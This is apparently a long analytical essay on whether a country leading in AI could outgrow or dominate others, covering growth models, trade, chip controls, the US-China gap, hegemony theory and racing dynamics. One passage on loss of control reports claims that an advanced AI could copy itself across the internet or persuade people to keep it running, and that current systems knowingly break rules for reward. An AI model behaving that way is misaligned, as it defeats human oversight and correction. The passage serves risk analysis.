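At any moment, the growth rate is k × Y, where Y is current output and the constant k sets how strongly size raises growth. Y₀ is output at the start. Suppose the leader starts with an output of 2, the follower starts with 1, and k is 0.05.

| Year | Leader's output | Leader's yearly growth rate | Follower's output | Follower's yearly growth rate |
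|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 10% | 1.00 | 5.0% |
| 5 | 4.0 | 20% | 1.33 | 6.7% |
| 8 | 10.0 | 50% | 1.67 | 8.3% |
| 9 | 20.0 | 100% | 1.82 | 9.1% |

The formula gives the leader infinite output in year 10, so the formula has to fail before then, when energy, materials or new ideas run short. But by year 9 the leader produces 11 times as much as the follower, up from twice as much. The follower's economy has grown by 82%, which would count as a boom today.

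This version leaves out trade. If countries trade freely, growth depends on the size of the whole trading bloc, and the United States on its own, with a quarter of world output, would fall behind a bloc of everyone else. A country therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks the United States could get there, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. A 25% share can't rise eightfold, so the comparison only works if American output rises eightfold relative to everyone else's. Britain is also a weak precedent because it began with a very small share and never came close to half. The United States and its allies are a more plausible candidate, since together they already produce more than half of world output.

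No country makes everything it needs, least of all advanced chips. Davidson imagines that the United States suddenly stops trading and that output everywhere falls to a third of its previous level. The American share of world output wouldn't change, but the loss would be enormous. Whether that loss would deter a government depends on how fast the economy could recover. At 2% growth a year, recovery would take 55 years. At 30% it would take about four years, and an economy that doubled every year would need 19 months. A fast-growing leader could therefore still depend on trade but not be deterred from ending it, because it would recover so quickly. It might not even have to stop trading, since the threat could win it better terms.

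One objection Davidson finds fairly convincing is that followers can copy the leader. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, it published a graph showing how performance improved with the computing power used to answer a question, and Davidson thinks the announcement alone made such systems much easier to reproduce. American companies would also compete to sell AI services abroad. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so a company could earn a lot by having its AI direct German workers in German factories, and the robots they built would then be in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to ban sales that make Americans richer.

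Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. The most likely way for this to happen is for an American-led bloc to extend today's chip controls to shut out authoritarian states. It could also happen if a small group seized power in the leading country and used obedient AI to run the government and much of the economy.

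Such a bloc would set a dangerous precedent for its own members. If 51 of 100 equal states can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson replies that a shared ideology or binding commitments could hold a bloc together. That may be too optimistic about the smaller members. South Korea or Poland would be helping the United States reach a position where it no longer needed them, and the June 2026 order cut off allies along with everyone else.

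A commenter on the LessWrong post *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that copying will get much harder once AI systems do the research, because no human employee will know the important secrets well enough to leak or sell them. The commenter claims that even a small country with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow the world if nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. Those conditions would be hard to meet, because a small country needs imported chips and its neighbours would have strong reasons to intervene. Secrecy would also protect designs better than products, which foreigners can buy and take apart. If AI research reached its limits while robots and factories still took years to build, other countries could obtain equally good AI in time to compete.

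A temporary lead could still become permanent if the leader used it to claim resources that nobody yet owns. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that collected solar energy in space could have a far larger economy than any country that didn't. Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output could take much more than 60% of those resources.

### Richer but less powerful

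Suppose one country produces 25 of the world's 100 units of output and grows by 30% a year, while the rest of the world grows by 3%. The table shows the result after ten years if both spend 3% of their output on their armed forces and the rest of the world always sells a tenth of its output to the leader.

| | At the start | After ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's output | 25 | 345 |
| Everyone else's output | 75 | 101 |
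| Leader's share of world output | 25% | 77% |
| Leader's military spending | 0.75 | 10.3 |
| Everyone else's military spending | 2.25 | 3.0 |
| Leader's imports from the others, as a share of its output | 30% | 2.9% |

The other states are now 34% richer in total, and also per person if their population hasn't changed. Judged by income, the leader has done them no harm. But its military budget has grown from a third of their combined budgets to more than three times their combined budgets. Both sides used to be vulnerable, but now almost all the vulnerability is on the other states' side. If trade stopped, they would still lose a market for a tenth of their output, while the leader would lose imports worth only 2.9% of its output.

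This loss of power can turn into a loss of income. The leader could demand tribute, openly or through licence fees and one-sided trade deals. It would have to take just over a quarter of the others' output to leave them poorer than at the start. That would raise its own income by about 7.5%, roughly what it gains from three months of growth, so the extra income alone gives it little reason to do this. It might care more about territory, military bases or obedience. Governments that resisted could face a cutoff or an attack, and either could easily destroy more than a quarter of a country's income.

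The leader could also make other countries poorer without intending to. If it had 77% of the world's income, its companies could bid up the price of oil, copper and farmland. If another country spends a fifth of its income on imported raw materials and their price triples, its usual purchases cost 40% more, which more than cancels a 34% rise in income. The country's actual loss would be smaller because it would use less of these materials, and countries that sell them would gain.

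All this assumes growth of 30% a year, which is unprecedented in a large economy. With growth of 5%, the leader's share after ten years would be only 29%. *How to accelerate catch-up growth after transformative AI* (Proenca 2026) cites the economists Benjamin Moll and Alex Imas, who consider 4% to 5% a reasonable expectation and double-digit growth in the next 10 to 15 years "extremely unlikely". Proenca expects faster growth, but doesn't predict when it might begin.

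### When labour loses its value in trade

The example also assumed that the rest of the world kept growing at 3%. Poorer countries might not, because many have grown by selling the products of cheap labour, which robots and AI could make less valuable. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, analyse this with a model of world output:

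Y = K^α × L^(1−α)

K is capital, including machines and skills; L is unskilled labour; and α is the share of world income that goes to the owners of capital. Companies adopt automation only if it increases output, but it also raises α, so workers get a smaller share of a larger total.

Suppose the world has two units of capital per worker, and automation raises capital's share of income, α, from 0.4 to 0.5. Output rises by 7% while wages fall by 11%. A country that depends on selling labour-intensive goods loses 11% of its income, although the world is richer. With ten units of capital per worker, the same change would raise output by 26% and wages by 5%. Machines only slightly better than the workers they replace are therefore the most likely to lower wages, because they add little output.

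These are short-run effects. Over time, higher profits encourage people to build more machines. Korinek and Stiglitz show that if labour is the only input the economy can't produce more of, workers usually end up better off. But if land or minerals are scarce too, their owners may capture the gains. When machines can replace people completely, no employer will pay a person more than the equivalent machine costs. Exporters of raw materials could also lose, because AI may help factories use less of them.

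The model exaggerates the danger to a poor country when its exports lose value, because in the model that country makes no consumer goods and can't switch to producing its own. Real countries can, so at worst they lose their gains from trade.

When automation enriches some Americans and impoverishes others, Congress can tax the winners to help the losers. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that no institution can do the same across borders. The government of Bangladesh can't tax the owners of a foreign robot factory that has put Bangladeshi garment workers out of work.

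Proenca describes why losing exports could hurt a country's growth for decades. Exports earn the dollars that pay for foreign equipment, expose local firms to demanding customers, and give them a bigger market than the one at home. Fast growth in the leading economies would also attract investors from everywhere and push up interest rates. A machine that costs $100 and earns $12 a year is worth buying for a firm that borrows at 8% but not at 15%. Even if no government withheld any technology, poor countries could fall into a trap in which low investment slows their growth and slow growth leaves them too little to invest.

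AI that does only office work would help poor countries less than rich ones. Most people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo work in farming, and a big AI-powered legal industry wouldn't give them roads or food. They would still get cheap chatbots and probably better medicines. Proenca calls this scenario close to the worst case and advises poor countries to help their firms acquire AI-powered machines of their own.

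The export route was already narrowing for other reasons. The economist Dani Rodrik (2026) warns in *How I Became a Manufacturing Skeptic* that African countries copying East Asia would at best get a few productive factories connected to world markets, while most workers stayed in low-productivity jobs. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The End of Convergence* likewise finds that many poorer countries have no clear way to industrialise. AI may close a route that some countries had little chance of using anyway, so future studies shouldn't attribute the whole loss to AI.

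Here too, a country can fall behind without becoming poorer. Coefficient Giving notes that Mali's income per person was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today. British incomes rose much more than fivefold in that time, so Malians also became richer, but far more slowly than they might have.

### How closely do followers keep up?

A runaway lead requires rivals to fail to keep up, and so far Chinese developers have stayed fairly close. In data through the end of 2025, Epoch AI found that every frontier model since 2023 was American and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, trailed by an average of three months in Epoch AI's 2025 estimate and four months in its later estimate, which starts in January 2026. This one-month difference is too small to show that the lead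 is widening.

Other measures pointed to a narrowing gap for most of 2026. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that Chinese models trailed US models by 6% in June, compared with 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The gap was about 3% by October, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper. In July Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a very large open-weight model. It beat Anthropic's Fable 5, then five weeks old, on 12 of the 35 tests that Moonshot published, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). Moonshot chose the tests, so they probably favor its model.

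The trend may have since reversed. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. A nine-month gap would still be within the range Epoch AI found for earlier years.

Percentage gaps can also make a lead look smaller than it is. If one model gets 97 of 100 questions right and another gets 94, their scores differ by about 3%, but the weaker model makes twice as many mistakes. As both approach a perfect score, the gap has to shrink, even if the stronger model's lead is growing on harder work that the test leaves out.

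Followers stay close partly through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers to a large number of questions. This is much cheaper than discovering how to produce such answers from scratch. In September 2026, US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation on an "industrial" scale. An American official told Reuters that it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

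Distillation helps a follower keep pace more than overtake, because somebody has to build the stronger model first. The follower also needs access to that model, so the Chokepoint World scenario of Winter-Levy and co-authors depends partly on the leading companies learning to block distillation.

### Chips, factories and robots

Better software can't by itself replace the Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories that advanced chips require. This dependence is a serious obstacle to the United States acting alone, but a much smaller one to an American-led bloc, because most of the essential suppliers are in allied countries. It also makes catching up harder for China, which is outside the bloc.

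Physical work may slow the leader more. According to Stanford HAI, robots succeeded at only 12% of real household tasks, although they reached 89.4% on a set of simulated ones. Suppose 60% of the work in an economy is mental and 40% is physical, and producing anything requires both. If AI did all the mental work instantly and everyone moved into physical jobs, output could rise to at most two and a half times its original level. Over ten years, that is just under 10% growth a year. Growth of 30% a year for a decade would also require capable robots and factories to build them in large numbers.

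Davidson estimates that machines and factories could double about once a year soon after AGI arrives, if AI and robots do the building. That is a guess, but it suggests how a physical bottleneck might delay a runaway lead without preventing it. The delay would give other countries more time to copy the leader, find suppliers or form alliances.

### Is the leader speeding up?

The best evidence that leads could widen comes from inside Anthropic. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks there in 2026 studying internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, as Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. By METR's measure, the company made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two. METR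 confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause and thought AI's help with the research explained most of the acceleration. It found no bottleneck holding progress back.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. Estimates of the speed-up range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis, and the figure falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. AI may also be improving faster at work that a computer can grade than at messier work. Anthropic's AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers there saw signs that this might come soon.

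The acceleration is probably real, but METR compared Anthropic with its own past, not with its rivals. Suppose a follower is seven months behind when the leader's research doubles in speed. If the follower never speeds up, after a year it is 19 months behind, measured in months of progress at the old pace. If it gets the same boost seven months later, when its own AI is good enough, the gap grows to 14 of those months and stops there. The leader now covers that distance in seven months, so the delay is the same as before, but the difference in ability is twice as large. The lead keeps growing only if each improvement in AI speeds up research further or the follower misses out on the boost, which might happen if it lacked the chips to run enough AI researchers.

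Davidson thought a leader would need a large government effort to keep its technology from spreading, but companies have commercial reasons to do some of that work themselves, at least for research methods. Anthropic, for example, removed from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because the information "could accelerate other AI developers".

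Secrecy can also hide a widening lead. METR judged that Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 understated how much the company's progress was accelerating. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI-driven research.

Comparisons between countries mostly use publicly available models. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. The American lead may therefore be larger than benchmarks suggest, unless Chinese companies are holding back equally strong models. If companies kept their best models to themselves, foreign users such as hospitals could lose access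 to them. Foreign developers could also lose one of their main ways of catching up, which is to train their own models on the outputs of stronger ones. Both could happen without any government ordering it.

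## Does it matter which state leads?

If a lead in AI freed a state from needing its trading partners, people elsewhere would have to accept whatever it chose to do. Even a state with a smaller lead makes choices that affect foreigners. It decides who may buy its best systems. Its companies' designs often become technical standards that firms abroad have to adopt or pay to replace. Its laws influence what AI systems will say, and its armed forces get new weapons first.

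Chinese law has required public AI services to uphold "core socialist values" since 2023, and Chinese models have tended not to answer questions about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square, so a student in Nairobi who learns history from such a model learns less about them. But in early 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained an open-weight DeepSeek model to answer these questions. A leading state therefore has much less control over the values in a model that others can modify than in one that runs only on its companies' computers.

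### A lead held by democracies

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued that democracies should lead in AI in an October 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*. The physicist Max Tegmark quotes the main passage in a reply, *The Hopium Wars*. Amodei wanted a coalition of democracies to secure its supply of chips, develop AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and would offer AI's benefits to more and more countries in exchange for their support for its strategy to promote democracy. Amodei hoped that even the coalition's worst adversaries would eventually be better off accepting the same offer than continuing to compete.

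Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) argues that the leading state's form of government matters. Dictators need people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. Autonomous weapons and AI surveillance could remove that limit, both at home and in conquered countries. Amodei worries most about China because it combines strong AI companies with an autocratic government that already uses AI for surveillance. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War.

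The June essay also proposes that coalition members share chips, coordinate safety rules, defend one another and perhaps align their medical rules to approve AI-designed drugs faster. In return, members would have to reject AI-powered repression. Amodei wants staying outside to become "less and less attractive", though he hopes the whole world will eventually join. Until then, people in undemocratic countries could wait longer for some of AI's benefits because of governments they did not choose.

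Amodei worries about democracies too, and ranks them second on his list of concerns, ahead of AI companies. A handful of people could operate AI weapons or surveillance, removing the need for cooperation that now restrains governments. He would ban domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda outright. His argument therefore supports an American lead only as long as the United States keeps its government in check. His company, Anthropic, would gain commercially from controls that hold back Chinese competitors, which is a reason to examine the argument closely but doesn't make it wrong.

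American politicians make a simpler version of the case. Senator Ted Cruz predicted that the winning nation's values "will dominate AI", according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025). In June 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead, according to *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026), an article on Senator Jim Banks's website.

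The Trump administration shares Amodei's goal but disagrees about what to sell. It wants American chips and models in use around the world, and has allowed Nvidia to ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Amodei likened such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the missile casings. Under American leadership, a third country could get very different terms depending on which of these approaches the United States follows.

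In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that democracies should stay strong enough to defend themselves, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". Bauschard questions how a slightly better model would turn into military domination, when factories, energy, minerals and alliances also matter. This objection is strong while the gap is a few months, but it would be weaker if AI research began to speed itself up and the leader pulled away. For that case, Bauschard asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make everything else irrelevant.

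### China's case for sharing

The Chinese government presents itself as the leader that would share AI with other countries. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned a conference in Shanghai that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. China also sponsored a 2024 United Nations resolution, adopted without a vote, on helping developing countries build AI capacity. Chinese officials promote open-source technology and criticise American export controls as an attempt to hold back other countries.

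Chinese state media apply the same reasoning to calls for caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei urged companies to slow improvements in AI capabilities so that work on the risks could keep up. The state-backed Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" directed at China, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). The editorial suggests that an American company would find it hard to persuade Beijing that a slowdown was about safety, though an editorial is not government policy.

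China's open models are valuable to countries that can't afford the best American ones, but they are weaker evidence of how China would behave if it led. As AI Frontiers pointed out in 2025, China was behind in both chips and models, so it had no realistic way to restrict access to them. China does lead in rare earths, and it has used that lead to cut off Japan and squeeze foreign car makers. The United States has also used its control over chips and models to exclude foreigners. A government that cares only about reliable access has little reason to trust either country with a monopoly.

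### Does the world need a dominant state?

A different argument, hegemonic stability theory, holds that the world benefits from having a dominant state, or hegemon, whatever its values. It starts from the idea that an open and stable system of world trade is roughly a public good, meaning that many countries can use it at once and it is hard to exclude any of them. Suppose this system is worth 100 to the world and costs 30 to maintain. If ten equal countries each receive a benefit of 10, none will pay the 30 alone, and each may wait for the others. But a country that receives 40 will pay the whole cost, because it still gains 10.

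The economist Charles Kindleberger used this idea to explain the Great Depression in *The World in Depression* (1973). He argued that some country had to keep its market open to other countries' unsold goods, lend to them in bad times and support banks in a crisis. Britain had done this before the First World War but could no longer afford to. The United States was large enough to afford it, but its domestic politics made it unwilling, and Congress raised tariffs in 1930. This history only partly supports the theory, because the country with the most to gain from stability failed to provide it.

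The political scientist Robert Gilpin put more weight on the hegemon's self-interest in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981). A dominant state writes rules that suit it, and other states accept them partly because of its power and partly because they benefit. Its lead shrinks over time as it pays to maintain this order and its technology spreads to rivals. Gilpin thought a major war had usually settled who would write the next set of rules. If that pattern held for AI, the contest for leadership could harm people abroad much more than either outcome would.

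GPS is a more recent example of both the generosity and the self-interest. The US armed forces run this satellite navigation system and let anyone in the world use it for free, but until 2000 they deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate. The European Union and China later built their own systems to avoid depending on the American one.

Robert Keohane argued in *After Hegemony* (1984) that cooperation can outlast the hegemon that started it. Governments often share an interest in cooperating but don't trust each other. An international institution can check who is keeping the rules, give every government the same information and save them from negotiating each problem from scratch. A government that breaks the rules also damages its reputation, which can make future deals harder. Because institutions are hard to build, states have reason to keep the ones they have even after the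 balance of power changes.

The 1970s seemed to support Keohane, because governments kept negotiating lower tariffs even though America's relative weight in the world economy had fallen and the postwar system of fixed exchange rates had collapsed. But the United States was still by far the largest economy, so the decade didn't show what would happen without a leader. A harder test came in 2019, when the World Trade Organization's appeals body could no longer hear cases because the United States had blocked so many appointments to it. The European Union, China and others set up a substitute in 2020, but it covers only disputes among its members. Institutions can therefore survive without the leading state's help, but they cover less when that state works against them.

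### Generous followers and a harsh leader

A leader's domestic institutions can also affect other countries. Daron Acemoglu, James Robinson and Thierry Verdier analyse this in *Asymmetric Growth and Institutions in an Interdependent World* (2017), which grew out of the question of why the United States doesn't adopt a Scandinavian welfare state.

In a model by Acemoglu and co-authors, entrepreneurs work harder at innovation if success pays far more than failure, so strong incentives bring inequality. Innovation raises productivity at home and advances the world frontier, on which all countries draw. A country with weaker incentives innovates less and stays somewhat poorer, but it keeps adopting ideas from the frontier and so eventually grows at the same rate as the leader. The economists call capitalism with strong incentives "cutthroat" and capitalism with weaker incentives "cuddly". If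 the most advanced countries contribute most to the frontier, the world tends to end up with some countries of each kind.

An example with invented numbers shows why neither kind of country wants to switch. Suppose inequality and insecurity do as much harm as a 20% loss of income in the leading country and a 5% loss in the follower.

| | Leader with high rewards | Follower with a strong welfare state |
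|---|---|---|
| Income | 100 | 85 |
| Income after subtracting the harm from inequality and insecurity | 80 | 80.75 |

The follower is poorer but slightly better off. If it copied the leader, its income would eventually rise to 100, but that would be worth only 80 to its people. If the leader copied the follower, its welfare would at first rise from 80 to 95, but no country would then advance the technological frontier as fast. If growth fell from 2% to 1.5% a year everywhere, the follower would start to lose immediately, and after about 35 years the former leader would be worse off than if it had not switched.

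People abroad can therefore benefit from a leader's harsh incentives without living under them. They have an interest in some country rewarding innovators heavily, but in the model it doesn't matter to them which one. If the countries start out alike, the model doesn't determine which will lead. A country can even gain if its trade unions or a social democratic party rule out very high rewards, because another country may then become the leader.

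The conclusion depends on ideas flowing freely to followers, as in Eaton and Kortum's work. Followers gain much less from a leader that keeps its technology secret. High rewards for innovators may also come from high prices that foreign customers pay. It is also uncertain how much a welfare state reduces innovation. The Finnish economists Mika Maliranta, Niku Määttänen and Vesa Vihriälä replied in 2012 that the Nordic countries innovate about as well as the United States, allowing for their size. A safety net may encourage people to start risky companies because they lose less if they fail.

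The model also assumes that the leader's ambitious entrepreneurs can only help foreigners. With AI, the loose rules that speed up innovation might also make a serious accident more likely, and followers would share that risk.

### Harm that crosses borders

Some dangers from AI would affect people in other countries no matter who built the system. Someone planning a biological attack could use a model from one country and order DNA from another, and an infectious disease would spread across borders. Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that by mid-2025 AI models were perhaps doubling or tripling the chance of success in several relevant areas. He also cited a study in which 36 of 38 DNA suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu.

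A country can't protect itself just by making its own developers careful. Anthropic's filters against helping with biological weapons account for almost 5% of the cost of running some of its models, so a competitor can save money by leaving them out. Open-weight models make protection harder because nobody can recall a downloaded model if it turns out to be dangerous. For the same reason, a hospital can keep using a downloaded model after a foreign government cuts off other services.

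Loss of control means that an AI system pursues goals its developers didn't intend and people can no longer correct or stop it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that a system far more capable than people could copy itself across the internet or persuade someone to keep it running. It cites evidence that current systems sometimes knowingly break rules to get a reward. How likely this is to cause a catastrophe is disputed. The paper quotes a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that such systems pose a large risk of human extinction or that they pose none.

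If the leading state lost control of the technology, its values would stop mattering because it would no longer be in charge. Much of the disagreement over racing comes from different estimates of this risk. Someone who puts the chance of losing control at 5% and fears permanent dictatorship will care a great deal about who wins, while someone who puts it at 80% will think the winner's identity affects only the remaining 20% of outcomes.

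### Does racing make developers less careful?

Tegmark, one of the more pessimistic group, calls the competition a "suicide race" rather than an ordinary arms race, because both sides lose if either builds human-level AI before anyone knows how to control it. He thinks the coalition's strategy virtually guarantees that China will race too, and that both sides will then cut corners on safety. He recommends developing only AI that people can control and holding back the rest until its makers can show it is safe, even if that takes another couple of decades. He argues that controllable AI could deliver most of the benefits in the meantime. But it could also help someone build the uncontrollable kind, and a long delay would harm people whose illnesses more advanced AI might have cured.

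Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman show how rivalry can reduce care in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, a developer can skip precautions to finish sooner. The level of precautions, s, runs from 0 to 1, and the winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Enmity, e, measures how much developers mind a rival's safe victory. It is 0 if they like it as much as their own and 1 if they think it as bad as a disaster. When two developers know each other's abilities and one is ahead by Δ, the leader's precautions come to

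s = Δ / e

up to a maximum of 1. If the leader took more, the follower would find it worthwhile to cut corners and overtake.

Suppose full precautions take a year, the leader is three months ahead, and enmity is 1. The leader then takes only a quarter of the precautions, and the chance of disaster is 75%. Doubling the lead to six months would cut that chance to 50%, and so would halving the enmity. A less hostile rivalry can therefore reduce the danger as much as a longer lead, though these figures are not estimates of the real danger.

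There is fairly little direct evidence that racing has already made AI less safe, and most of it is statements by politicians and companies. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that talk of an arms race has led American politicians to sacrifice regulation, and quotes politicians from both parties who want to beat China. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025) reports that OpenAI has opposed some copyright rules on the ground that they would hurt the United States in the race. Weaker copyright rules don't threaten safety, but the same argument could be made against almost any rule that slows developers down.

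Eric Schmidt told Congress in 2021 that America had to win. In a 2025 paper quoted by Rendall and colleagues, Schmidt, Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang warn that this reasoning could lead officials to accept a "double-digit risk" of losing control to avoid falling behind a rival.

It is also unclear how hard China is racing. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that Americans constructed almost all of the story that China is racing the United States to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Many of those who promote the story benefit from it. Rendall and colleagues likewise find little public sign that China is racing for superintelligence, though they warn that the American story could provoke China to start. Public statements are limited evidence, since a government could keep such a programme secret. Chinese companies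 are trying to match American models, but this does not show that their government seeks world domination.

### Would a leader use its lead to be careful?

Supporters of a democratic lead answer that it would make AI safer. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that a "healthy lead" would let the United States spend some of its advantage on getting safety right. Amodei argues that if export controls keep China from getting enough chips, democracies gain a buffer of perhaps a few years and can develop AI more carefully without losing. The formula supports them, since a bigger lead allows more precautions.

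But the formula assumes that the leader understands the risk of a disaster and wants to avoid it. Rendall and colleagues doubt that this is true of the Trump administration, which they think has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would do what people want. They also question whether China would let the United States gain a decisive advantage without responding. Cutting off China's supply of chips would lengthen the American lead but also make the two countries more hostile, and these effects could cancel out. A war over Taiwan would harm people everywhere, even if only through the loss of chips.

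Rivalry inside the leading country weakens the argument further. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the view that the real race to AGI is mainly between American companies. If two of them are a few weeks apart, neither can safely use a seven-month lead over China to slow down, because the other would overtake it. Amodei recognises this and wants common rules for companies in democracies. In January 2026 he thought even slowing AI substantially was "fundamentally untenable". By September he was calling on companies to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX endorsed his essay. President Trump played down the idea. A secure lead could allow more time for safety, but so far the US government has shown little interest in using it that way.

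### What depends on the leader's identity

Political freedom and safety from attack are the parts of welfare that depend most on which state leads, and the effect varies by country. For people in Taiwan, a decisive Chinese lead could mean losing their government, while a farmer in Bolivia might notice little difference. An American lead could be worse than a Chinese one for people in a country under American sanctions.

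Incomes depend less on the leader's politics, because cheaper imports and new ideas can reach other countries from a democracy or a dictatorship, as long as the leader keeps innovating and does not block their spread. A state's willingness to share can also change while it leads. The American programme PEPFAR helped to bring HIV drugs to millions of Africans, but in January 2025 a new administration froze foreign aid, which interrupted treatment in several countries. When a government chooses a patron for the next 20 years, the benefits it receives will also depend on the outcome of several elections or successions in that state.

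Other states would be exposed to an engineered pandemic or an uncontrolled AI system whichever state led, but the chance of either depends on how careful the leading developers are. A democracy may have some advantage because journalists, courts and voters can expose and punish recklessness, but it can also elect a government that removes safety rules to win the technology race. Even a careful leader would only partly protect people in other states if a less careful rival were close behind.

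## What follows for international governance of advanced AI?

A leader and a close rival would both be safer if they agreed to take the same precautions. But governments sometimes refuse agreements that would benefit everyone involved, because they worry about how a partner that gains more will use its advantage.

### Why states turn down good deals

A state's absolute gain from a deal is what the state itself gets. Its relative gain is what it gets compared with its partner. The political scientist Joseph Grieco put both into one formula in 1988, in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation*:

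U = V − k(W − V)

V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's, and k measures how much the state minds falling behind. U is the deal's value to the state after accounting for that concern, and the state refuses if U is negative. Suppose a deal would give A 3 and B 5. B would gain 2 more than A, so the deal is worth 3 − 2k to A. A therefore refuses if k exceeds 1.5, even though it would gain 3 by accepting.

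Grieco expected k, a state's sensitivity to gaps between its own gains and its partner's, to be small between old allies and large between rivals, especially when a partner could turn its gains into military strength. American policy towards Japan around 1990 only partly fits this expectation. Michael Mastanduno found that US officials tried to protect their lead over Japan in fighter aircraft and satellites, even though Japan was an ally. They did much less about high-definition television, which had fewer military uses.

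B can sometimes get A to accept the deal by paying it. If B pays 1, both gain 4, and A accepts regardless of its k. Such payments are harder to arrange when the gain is knowledge. If two countries pool their AI research, neither can be sure how much the other has learned, so they can't work out what payment would equalize their gains.

Robert Powell argued in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) that states' concern about each other's gains depends on whether force is a usable option. In his model, states care only about their own welfare, but they still reject an unequal deal if the partner could use its extra gains to attack them without unacceptable losses. When war would be too destructive, they accept the same deal. Nuclear weapons should therefore make the United States and China less worried about each other's gains, though an AI system that could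 find hidden missile submarines would make them more worried.

The concern also tends to weaken as the number of states grows, as Snidal showed in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991). Suppose a third state, C, takes no part in the deal and gains nothing. If A compares its own gain of 3 with the average gain of the other two, which is 2.5, it comes out ahead and accepts the deal at any k.

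Grieco objected in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993), an exchange with Powell and Snidal, that Snidal's assumptions avoided the problem. Snidal replied with a proof that did not use the disputed assumptions. For AI, much depends on which states a country fears. The United States worries far more about Chinese AI than about Brazilian AI, so having 190 other states in the world does little to ease a deal between the United States and China. Deals among the other 190 should be easier to reach.

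### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

Two simple games show why leaders' view of the competition matters. In both, two states each choose whether to hold back on dangerous AI development or race ahead. The table gives one state's payoffs, using invented numbers.

| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4 | 4 |
| It races and the other holds back | 5 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
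| It holds back and the other races | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get a payoff of 2, when each would have got 4 if both had held back. In the stag hunt, a state prefers to hold back if the other will. The name comes from a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, in which hunters must work together to catch a stag but each can catch a small animal alone.

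The outcome of a stag hunt depends on how much each state trusts the other to hold back. If a state thinks there is a 60% chance that the other will hold back, holding back is worth 2.4 on average and racing 2.6, so it races. At 70%, holding back is worth 2.8 and racing 2.7, so it holds back. The two choices are worth the same at two-thirds. Inspectors who can reliably show each government what the other is doing might be enough to raise both states' confidence above that level.

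In a prisoner's dilemma, better information doesn't help unless someone also punishes cheating. States that face each other repeatedly can punish it themselves by holding back only as long as the other side does. But if one round of cheating could bring a decisive advantage, there might be no later round in which to punish it.

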